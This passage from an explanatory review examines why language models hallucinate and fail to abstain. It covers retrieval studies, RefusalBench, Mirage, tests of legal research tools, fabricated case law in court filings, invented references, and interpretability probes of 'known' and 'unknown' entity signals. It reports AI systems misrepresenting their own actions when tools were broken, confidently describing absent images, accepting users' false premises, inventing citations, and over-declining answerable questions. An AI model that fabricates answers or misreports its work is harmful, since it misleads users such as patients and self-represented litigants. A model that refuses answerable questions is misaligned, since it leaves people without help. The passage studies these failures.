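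These figures don't show that the text did harm. They appear to come from FreshQA, where Gemini 1.5 Pro also declined every question without retrieval. Most of the FreshQA passages contained enough to answer the question, so abstentions should have fallen sharply with retrieval.

Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no added text and 66.1% when the added text was insufficient. However, the second figure covers only questions for which retrieval failed to find enough information, and those may be harder. A fair test would ask the same questions with and without the insufficient passages.

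Joren and colleagues did publish results for one small model, Mistral 7B, on the same questions with and without retrieval:

| Question set | Retrieved text | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | No | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| MuSiQue | Yes | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| HotPotQA | No | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
| HotPotQA | Yes | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |

Retrieval reduced Mistral's wrong answers on both sets, though only slightly on MuSiQue. These totals combine sufficient and insufficient passages, so errors on the insufficient ones could have increased even though the total fell. The study gives good evidence that models often answer wrongly from insufficient text, but weaker evidence that they would have made fewer errors with no text.

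### Passages with other defects

A passage can also fail by contradicting itself or by giving the wrong level of detail. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that leading models had answered correctly and used language models to introduce defects into the question or passage. In one type of defect, the passage gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. In another, the user asks for a city's average income but the passage gives only two people's salaries. Muhamed and colleagues kept a changed question only if every model acting as a checker approved it. An expert then reviewed 180 examples from each of the two resulting sets and accepted 93.1% from the single-passage set and 88.3% from the multi-document set.

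Each model was instructed to answer or to give a code for its reason for declining. With a single passage, Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy, at 73.0%. With several documents, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 47.4%. A model that declined but gave the wrong reason also lost credit, so the errors were not necessarily all fabricated answers.

Given a single passage, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it often gave the wrong reason for declining. It also declined more than 60% of the answerable questions. Muhamed and colleagues had given those questions slight defects that a competent reader could resolve, so GPT-4o would probably decline a smaller share of ordinary answerable questions. Models that answered fewer of the questions they should have declined also tended to decline more of the answerable ones.

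Models did best when information was plainly missing and worst when details didn't match. Some of their success with missing information may come from habit, since they often cited missing information when the defect was something else. Still, the results suggest that models notice a missing name more easily than they notice that a passage's figures, though of the right kind, don't support the requested answer.

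Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens to reason improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. Using a larger model didn't consistently help either. Llama's refusal accuracy roughly tripled between its 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions, while Qwen 1.5's stayed below 17% at every size.

### Missing images and broken tools

An absent image should be easier to notice than an absent fact, because the model doesn't have to read closely to see that nothing is there. OpenAI tested models on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with all the images removed. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3 gave a deceptive response 87% of the time and GPT-5's reasoning version 9%. OpenAI's launch announcement describes these failures as confident answers about images that didn't exist.

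In a similar test, OpenAI disabled the models' web-browsing tools or set them to return errors. The rate of deceptive responses fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for GPT-5. OpenAI calls a response deceptive if it misrepresents what the model did or how it reasoned, which doesn't establish that the model intended to mislead anyone.

GPT-5's training included these situations. OpenAI removed important content from users' requests and broke the tools in some tasks, then rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. AbstentionBench covers a wider range of unanswerable questions, and the improvement there was much smaller, with recall rising from 44% to 53%. GPT-5 may therefore have learned to recognize particular kinds of missing material better than missing information in general.

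In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates on a broader test. They removed the images from questions in 20 categories, including medicine, science and everyday scenes, and counted how often a model described visual details without expressing doubt or acknowledging that the image was missing. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did so more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions commonly used in evaluations raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

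The difference from OpenAI's 9% may come from the images, prompts and model settings, or from how replies were classified. A low rate on missing charts doesn't guarantee a low rate on missing medical scans. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Its diagnoses leaned toward disease rather than normal findings, and included heart attacks and melanoma. If a person's skin photograph failed to upload, the model could still tell them they have melanoma.

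Ordinary accuracy scores can hide this failure. On six standard sets of visual questions, four leading models kept an average of 70–80% of their usual accuracy without the images. Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. It beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on a held-out test, because so many answers could be guessed from the wording of the questions.

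Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training may produce this behavior. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer, and let H measure how uncertain the answer is. The best model that ignores images has a higher training loss than the best model that uses them, by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

If a model can guess most answers from the wording of the questions, training does little to make it use the image. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question about scans is "yes" 90% of the time, and the scan always settles it. Ignoring the scan then adds only 0.47 bits to the training loss per question, compared with 1 bit if the answers were evenly split. The training examples also never pair a question with a missing or wrong image, so they don't penalize a model for answering in those cases.

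Ahmed and colleagues added such examples, pairing each question with its correct image, a blank image, an unrelated image, and a wrong image of the same general kind. On questions held back from training, the ten open models gave unsupported answers to 45–88% of the blank and wrong images before training and 3–18% after. The models stopped inventing answers for blank images, and most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same general kind, such as another patient's X-ray. Human annotators also disagreed more often about these cases.

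This training can remove most unsupported answers, but it also makes the model decline some questions when it has the right image. Across four training runs of the same model, the rate of these false abstentions ranged from 3.5% to 25%.

### Retrieval as an alternative to abstention

If the missing fact exists somewhere, finding it is more useful than saying "I don't know". In OpenAI's tests of long answers about people and places, reported by Human Progress quoting *Nature*, web browsing reduced the share of false claims from 1.4% to 0.8% for GPT-5 and from 7.9% to 5.1% for o3. Even without browsing, GPT-5 had a smaller share of false claims than o3 had with it.

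A system that retrieves text before answering still has to detect when its search has failed, so that it can abstain. Joren and colleagues combined a label for whether the retrieved text was sufficient with the model's confidence estimate to predict whether an answer would be wrong. The system declines when the predicted risk is above a cut-off that its operator chooses. They rejected the simpler rule of declining whenever the text is insufficient, because it would lose the many correct answers that models give in those cases.

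Among the questions the models answered, the method raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% in the main results. The benefit varied, and for Gemma on MuSiQue the sufficiency label gave no improvement over the confidence estimate alone. The method also does not help a model read a sufficient passage correctly.

Training the model itself to notice insufficient text was less successful. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 that had insufficient text. On MuSiQue, the share of questions the model declined fell from 11.8% before training to 2.2% after, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning with all the original answers left in place reduced abstentions to zero, so the "I don't know" examples had some effect, but too little to offset the rest of the training. The experiment tested only one small model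 and one training recipe, and results varied greatly between saved versions of the model.

Another option is to keep searching. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that breaks a complex question into parts and searches repeatedly for sufficient context before it answers. This can help when the first search finds a project's documents but not the specifications of the server the project used. If no document in the collection gives those specifications, the system must eventually stop searching and say that it couldn't find the answer.

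## Studies of systems in use: law, references, health, public services and news

Most of the tests described so far use questions designed to expose one weakness. Other studies come closer to ordinary use, with questions about court decisions, vaccines, benefits and the news, and documents filed in real lawsuits. Their results matter more directly to users, but the causes of the errors are harder to identify. A model may lack the fact, but it may also misread a document, rely on a bad source, or accept a mistake in the user's question. Training a model to admit ignorance would mainly help when it lacks the fact.

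### Court decisions from memory

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked four models from 2023 about American federal court cases. They drew 5,000 cases from each of three levels: the Supreme Court, the 13 courts of appeals below it, and the 94 district courts, where most federal cases begin. They ran more than 800,000 queries covering 14 kinds of question, and could check the answers to nine kinds against legal databases.

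On the checkable questions, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. All four models are long out of date, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the rates. With the models' results combined, errors were least common on Supreme Court cases and most common on district court cases. Within the Supreme Court cases, three of the four models did much better on roughly the most prominent tenth, with prominence measured by how other cases cite them. This fits the earlier findings on rare facts.

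GPT-4's results on individual questions are less tidy. The table shows how often it hallucinated when the prompt included three sample questions with answers.

| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Did it affirm or reverse the lower court? | 45% | 50% | not asked |
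| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| What is a quotation from it? | 85% | 64% | 74% |

The perfect score in the first row required almost no knowledge, because the question included the case's citation. A citation names the series of volumes that published the case, and one of those series contains only Supreme Court cases. For a district court case, the model had to choose among 94 courts, so some of the increase in errors comes from the larger number of possible answers. GPT-4 did little better than a coin toss at saying whether a court affirmed or reversed.

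Dahl and colleagues counted abstentions as non-hallucinations and report that they were generally rare. Requests for quotations look like an exception. For appeals court cases, GPT-3.5's hallucination rate rose from about 0% without sample answers in the prompt to about 100% with three, and GPT-4's rose from 0.1% to 64%. The models probably declined when the prompt had no samples, and the samples led them to produce something that looked like a quotation. Adding samples would hardly have removed knowledge of the real quotations.

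### Legal research tools that search

Legal publishers presented search as the solution to fabricated answers. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters made similar claims for the tools it sells through Westlaw. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these products between March and May 2024 in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They publicly registered their 202 questions before testing, so they couldn't select questions that the tools had got wrong.

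The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. A response was incomplete if it declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citing anything.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

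Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's low hallucination rate mostly by giving few complete answers. It searches only a collection of articles by the publisher's own lawyers. When it answered directly, its answers were not significantly more trustworthy than those of GPT-4 without search. GPT-4 was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, so the comparison shows little about how often it would have abstained without that instruction.

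Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool could search case law and statutes that, in principle, held everything needed to answer the questions, but many of their errors were misreadings. Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*, a case about repaying fraudulent loans. In a case about the online game *Second Life*, it presented the defendant company's announcement as the court's ruling. According to another answer, Nebraska's Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. The tools only occasionally invented something outright, as when Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist.

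An answer can also cite a real case and still be wrong. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case that another judge had decided. The answer is "hallucination-free" in the publisher's narrow sense because it links to a real case. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because the user can find them only by reading and understanding the source.

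The study can separate misreading from invention by comparing answers with the cited cases. It can't always show whether the search step failed first, because outsiders don't see everything the search passed to the model, and insufficient retrieved text can also lead to wrong answers. The products have also changed since the tests, with LexisNexis releasing a new version soon afterward.

### Invented cases in court filings

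In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes this case and the many that followed. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that involve material fabricated by AI. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

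The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. A little over halfway through the fourth quarter, there were 117. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully, and some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet, so the decline doesn't measure how much the models improved.

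The database also misses many cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, lists likely reasons: many hallucinations go unnoticed, judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings rarely appear in searchable collections. Charlotin himself thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered. Nobody can calculate an error rate to check this, because nobody knows how many court filings contain AI-written text.

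Invented cases are the most common problem in Charlotin's database. When it held around 1,800 cases, Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) counted about 1,500 instances of invented case law, 750 of misrepresented case law and 500 of false quotations. A single filing can contain several kinds. Misreadings were more prominent in Magesh and colleagues' study, probably in part because the tools it tested searched real cases. People in Charlotin's database mostly used ordinary chatbots, especially ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Judges can also catch invented cases more easily, because a search for them finds nothing, while noticing a misreading requires reading the decision.

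### Invented references in research

Academic references raise a similar problem, which the singleton theory has trouble explaining. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, a study in *JMIR Mental Health*, had GPT-4o write six short literature reviews in June 2025. The reviews covered major depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, which differ in how much research exists on them. GPT-4o wrote a general overview of each disorder and a specialized review of its digital treatments. The researchers then searched for every reference.

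GPT-4o produced 176 references. According to *Study*, a news report on the results (Mallett, 2025), 35 were invented (19.9%) and 77 were real and fully accurate. The other 64 were real publications with mistakes in details such as the date or page numbers.

More than 94% of the invented references came with a DOI, a code that should link to the publication. Of these codes, 64% led to real papers on unrelated topics and the rest didn't work. A reader who checks only that the link opens would accept most of these references.

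Comparing the three disorders could show whether GPT-4o invents more references when there is less research. The total of 35 isn't enough to tell, because the invented references could be spread evenly or concentrated in the less-studied disorders. Even if there were clearly more for those disorders, GPT-4o may have learned less about the smaller literature, or it may have run out of suitable papers to cite and made up the rest. In either case, it could have avoided the error by giving a shorter list.

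### Health questions

An audit in the journal *BMJ Open* tested five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI, on 50 medical questions. LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says* reports that half of the answers were "somewhat" or "highly" problematic. The share was highest for Grok (58%), followed by ChatGPT (52%) and Meta AI (50%). The chatbots rarely refused to answer, and their references were often incomplete or invented.

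"Problematic" is a broader category than hallucination, because an answer can be incomplete or lack an important warning without containing a made-up fact. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. Missing knowledge could explain this difference, but so could the large amount of bad diet and fitness advice on the web. The researchers also mention models' tendency to agree with users. Grades for answer quality can't separate these causes.

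Some of the questions were adversarial. One asked which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy for treating cancer, which assumes that some are. The 50% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often a chatbot answers ordinary health questions badly. Such questions are still worth testing, because a patient who already doubts chemotherapy may ask them.

### Public services

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organization, tested models on the kind of questions people ask about taxes, benefits and other government services. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes the study, which used more than 22,000 prompts and compared the answers with official government information. The models included Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o and small open models.

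Many answers were correct, but quality varied widely, particularly on specialized or less common questions. The models rarely admitted that they didn't know an answer and attempted every question, even when their answers were incomplete or wrong. Of the studies of systems in use, this one gives the most direct evidence that models seldom abstain. However, it doesn't count the questions the models couldn't answer, so it doesn't show how often they gave a false answer instead of abstaining.

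Some of the mistakes could cost people money. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave the wrong conditions for Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died, so someone who believed the answer might not claim it.

The Open Data Institute found that giving models examples of good answers made their answers shorter but less accurate, with more information that the government's website didn't support. Models also did worse on Dahl and colleagues' requests for quotations when they were given examples. In both studies, the examples may have shown the models what an answer should look like without supplying the facts it needed.

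Comparing an answer with official guidance can show that it is wrong, but not why. Models did worse on uncommon questions, which fits the pattern of more errors on rare facts. A model could also have learned an old rule or confused two benefits with similar conditions.

### News and facts that change

A different kind of error occurs when facts change and an answer that was right for years becomes wrong. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The questions range from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Most concern current facts and rules, not breaking news.

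The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, or a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, gives examples that show different causes:

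- **Outdated information:** On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as a weekly payment to asylum seekers, a rate that had changed to £9.95 in June 2025.
- **A faulty calculation:** Asked how many migrants arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini gave 12,210. It had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals, which left the arrivals of 1 August in the answer.
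- **Inconsistency:** Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the right year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others.

Unlike a single test, repeating the questions every day can show that a chatbot sometimes finds a fact it gets wrong on other days. A chatbot that answers "2025" on Sunday and "2022" on Monday could evidently get the information, so its error isn't simply a case of lacking a fact. The small-boats error is an even clearer example, because Gemini had accurate figures and combined them wrongly.

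In a separate analysis reported in August, Full Fact (2026) came closer to testing breaking news. It asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after it published its own articles about them. Multiple models gave misinformation at both stages. Before a fact-check exists, a chatbot may find little except the false claim. If it still gives misinformation after the fact-check is published, it has either not found the correction or not used it.

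Another study of news also found problems with sources. Journalists at 22 public service media organizations in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot questions about the news. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 45% of more than 3,000 responses had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems affected 31% of responses, factual errors 20% and missing context 14%. The widely quoted 45% is more than double the share with factual errors.

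Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) examined which websites six chatbots cited when they answered questions about stories from six regional BBC services. Only one of these services publishes in English, but nine of the ten most-cited websites were mainly in English, and the chatbots cited English Wikipedia most. A chatbot can summarize an English-language source accurately and still be wrong about a local story, because the source may give different figures. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* recommends giving models a curated database of evidence, though it warns that keeping one up to date is difficult.

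### Mistakes in the user's question

People often ask about rules they have partly misunderstood. The British consumer organization Which? tested chatbots with a question about ISAs, tax-free savings accounts with an annual limit of £20,000. The question gave the limit as £25,000. According to TechRound, ChatGPT and Copilot didn't correct the mistake and gave guidance that could have led the user to break the tax rules.

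This looks like agreement with the user, but the chatbots may have lacked the correct limit. To tell which, a researcher would also have to ask for the limit without suggesting a figure. A model that answers £20,000 to that question but accepts £25,000 when the user suggests it has the correct information and fails to use it.

Dahl and colleagues asked for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled various cases that it had never overruled, and GPT-4 accepted the false premise 53% of the time. When they asked about cases that the Court had overruled, GPT-4 gave a wrong year 81% of the time. GPT-4 seems to have had little information about which cases were overruled and when, so it often had no basis for contradicting the user.

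A model can reject a false premise without knowing the facts. Llama 2 almost never accepted one in these tests, but it often rejected the premise by claiming that a real case or judge didn't exist.

The legal research tools had their highest accuracy on questions with false premises, perhaps because a search can find the law that contradicts the user. The grading also helped because, on these questions only, Magesh and colleagues gave credit for a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources.

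### Why a hidden gap is a safety problem

People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, which also makes it hard for them to recognize a false one. A broken calculator that shows an error message is less dangerous than one that shows a plausible wrong number. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, says chatbots use the same confident tone whether an answer is correct, out of date or about something that hasn't happened.

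Readers may not be able to judge a chatbot's answer by how professional it looks. Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions about the news. It found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. This evidence is weak, because Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model. Anthropic asked to review the underlying data in response.

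According to Computer Weekly, the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, found that leading models still give confident wrong answers at significant rates. It also found that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems, including chatbots, because they miss signs of error or trust the system's judgment above their own. That finding covers automated systems in general and doesn't establish how often people act on a chatbot's invented answer.

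Court filings show that some people trust a model's output even after being warned about errors in it. In a Louisiana case reported by The Straits Times, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a lawyer's brief. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were misrepresented or didn't appear in the cited decisions, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a course on using AI. Charlotin's database contains many such failures, but it can't show how common they are, because nobody counts the drafts in which the user caught the error.

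Courts also have unusually good protection against false answers. The opposing lawyer has a reason to look up every citation, and the judge can punish whoever invented one. Nobody checks the answer for a parent who reads that changing a birth certificate requires a court order, or for a traveler who reads Copilot's claim, reported by Which?, that a canceled or delayed flight always brings a full refund. If they act on these answers, the loss is unlikely to appear in any database. These studies document advice that could cause harm but don't follow users to see whether it did.

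Dahl and colleagues argue that the risk is greatest for those who could benefit most, such as people without a lawyer. Such people are more likely to need information about a lower court, to start from a mistaken idea of the law, and to be unsure how far to trust the answer. Hicks reports that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. For them, "I don't know" is safer than an invented case, but a model that abstains when it could have answered correctly also harms them, because they may have nobody else to ask.

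## Measurements of confidence and internal activity: whether models register that they do not know

A chatbot that gives a lifespan for an animal that doesn't exist may have no internal signal that distinguishes this question from one it can answer, or it may have such a signal and answer anyway. If the signal exists, a developer can try to make the model act on it. Otherwise, the developer has to create one or supply the missing information.

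Researchers have looked for a signal that a model does not know the answer in the model's own estimate of whether it is right, in disagreement among its answers to a repeated question, and in its internal activity. Most of them score a signal by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the signal gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. Only the ranking counts, so a signal that gives every right answer 2% confidence and every wrong answer 1% scores 1 despite being badly calibrated.

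### The model's own estimate

One way to find out whether a model is sure of an answer is to ask it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. They had the model answer a question, then showed it its answer and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. Their measure, P(True), is the probability the model gave to "A".

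Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50% for most answers. Including twenty examples improved the calibration. On short questions, showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped. With these changes, the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

Models of every size were better at judging a smaller model's answers than their own. Kadavath and colleagues suggest this may be because a model's own answers lie close to its dividing line between valid and invalid, or because the model is overconfident about them.

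Another of their tests came closer to abstention by letting the model reject all the listed answers. The largest model was well calibrated when it chose among specific answers to a multiple-choice question. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", its accuracy and calibration both fell, and it chose the new option too rarely.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained the models to predict their success before answering. They called this estimate P(IK), for "I know". They had the model answer each TriviaQA question 30 times, then trained an extra output to predict the share of right answers from the question alone. On new TriviaQA questions, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant document, although the training had used only questions without documents.

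This result doesn't show that the original model already had such an estimate, because the training adjusted the whole model, not just the new output. The target also counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Researcher Owain Evans gave the example of asking for a composite number (one that has divisors besides 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers in that range at random will be right about 75% of the time.

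### Disagreement between repeated answers

DeepSeek gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which showed from its answers alone that it was guessing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of disagreement into a measure. It focuses on wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that the same question produces different answers on different runs. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

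Their method has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Another language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.
3. A program computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

If P(c) is the probability of the meaning c, the semantic entropy is

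SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

In the simplest version, P(c) is the share of the ten answers with meaning c. If all ten agree, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A system can decline to answer when the entropy is above a chosen cut-off. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues applied to GPT-5 and other models works similarly but uses only two answers.

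Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B what the protein STARD10 does. The protein transfers lipids, but the model's answers included regulating a growth pathway, organizing the cell's skeleton and controlling recombination during cell division. Each answer sounds plausible alone, but the differences between them show that the model was guessing.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording. Comparing the meanings of repeated answers was therefore more informative than asking the model about its answer. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that models "just don’t know they know what they don’t know". The experiment supports a plainer claim, that an outside program can predict many of a model's errors by comparing its answers. A user normally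 gets only one answer and so can't see whether repeated answers would disagree.

The grouping step can cause false alarms. When Llama 2 sometimes gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method treated these as different answers and flagged the question. The method also misses wrong answers that a model gives every time, such as a misconception it learned in training.

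Semantic entropy did much worse at identifying questions that have no answer. When Nguyen and colleagues tested it on their mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, its average AUROC for each model was between 0.42 and 0.60, close to chance. One likely reason is that ten replies of "I don't know" agree with one another as well as ten correct answers do. A passage with one plausible wrong answer could also lead a model to repeat that answer ten times.

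### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from these activations, such as whether the model will answer correctly.

Farquhar and colleagues trained a probe of this kind on the activations of each model's final layer. Its average AUROC was 0.687, lower than that of semantic entropy. The probe did even worse when trained on one question set and tested on another.

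Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), which is also computed from the model's activations, had the same problem. The table shows its AUROC for the largest model after training on trivia alone and after training on four kinds of question.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four sets |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
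| LAMBADA (completing a story) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training models on trivia to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer, carried over well to arithmetic but poorly to stories, where they gave nearly every question a low score. Training on more varied tasks improved the predictions even on GSM8K, a set of math word problems that was in neither training set. Larger models also transferred better. These models date from 2022, so the results may understate what current models can do.

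Poor transfer makes it unclear what such a classifier has learned. Kadavath and colleagues warn that it may have learned which questions are hard in general, not which ones the model can answer. To check, they compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own success slightly better than the other's, so part of the signal is specific to the model.

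A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about whether the model will answer correctly, but not that the model uses this information when it answers. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the signal the probe detects and see whether the answer changes.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment on the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They mainly used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They first asked each model for facts about every name. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the names in between.

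They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Each direction often corresponds to a recognizable property of the text. Some were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one direction responded to "Michael Jordan", and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men*. The same directions distinguished known from unknown names for all four kinds of name. On the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" directions were more active and the "known" ones less active.

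To test whether these directions affect the answer, Ferrando and colleagues changed the activations x at the name and the tokens that follow the question:

x_new = x + αd

Here d is the chosen direction and α sets the strength of the change. Adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly every question, even one about where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often.

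Adding the "known" direction reduced abstentions only slightly overall, but it could make the model fabricate an answer. When asked about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, the unaltered model declined to give a birth date. With the direction added, it called him a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994.

The direction therefore has a causal effect on abstention, at least when the change is large. The researchers used values of α about twice the overall size of the activations, so the natural signal may have a weaker effect. The results were also weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

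Ferrando and colleagues found these directions in the pretrained model, but the directions also affected how often the chat version declined to answer. This helps explain why, in Liu and colleagues' tests, the pretrained Llama 2 hardly ever declined questions about invented things. Pretraining may teach a model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and later training may teach it to say "I don't know" when a name is unfamiliar.

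A model can have a usable sign in its activations that a name is unfamiliar and still claim to know it. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given name, the smaller Gemma model leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names, and changing the directions shifted these replies only slightly.

### How a familiar name can lead to a false answer

Researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. They found "features", similar to Ferrando and colleagues' directions, that correspond to being unable to answer. These appear to be active by default when a user asks the chat model a question. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress the default ones, and the model answers "Basketball".

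The researchers then turned on the familiar-name features in the question about Batkin. The model stopped declining and named a sport seemingly at random, in one case chess.

The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The features for familiar names were weakly active, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the familiar-name features down far enough, Haiku declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

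Haiku evidently recognized Karpathy's name but could not recall one of his papers. A signal that tracks familiarity is unreliable in such cases, because a model can have seen a name thousands of times and still lack the fact it needs. This could also explain some of the invented references that the singleton theory doesn't account for, although we can't tell how many from one example.

The Anthropic researchers examined only a few prompts and describe the mechanism as a partial explanation. They too needed strong interventions. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan, although the equivalent change made the small Gemma model decline one about LeBron James.

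### The balance between answering and abstaining

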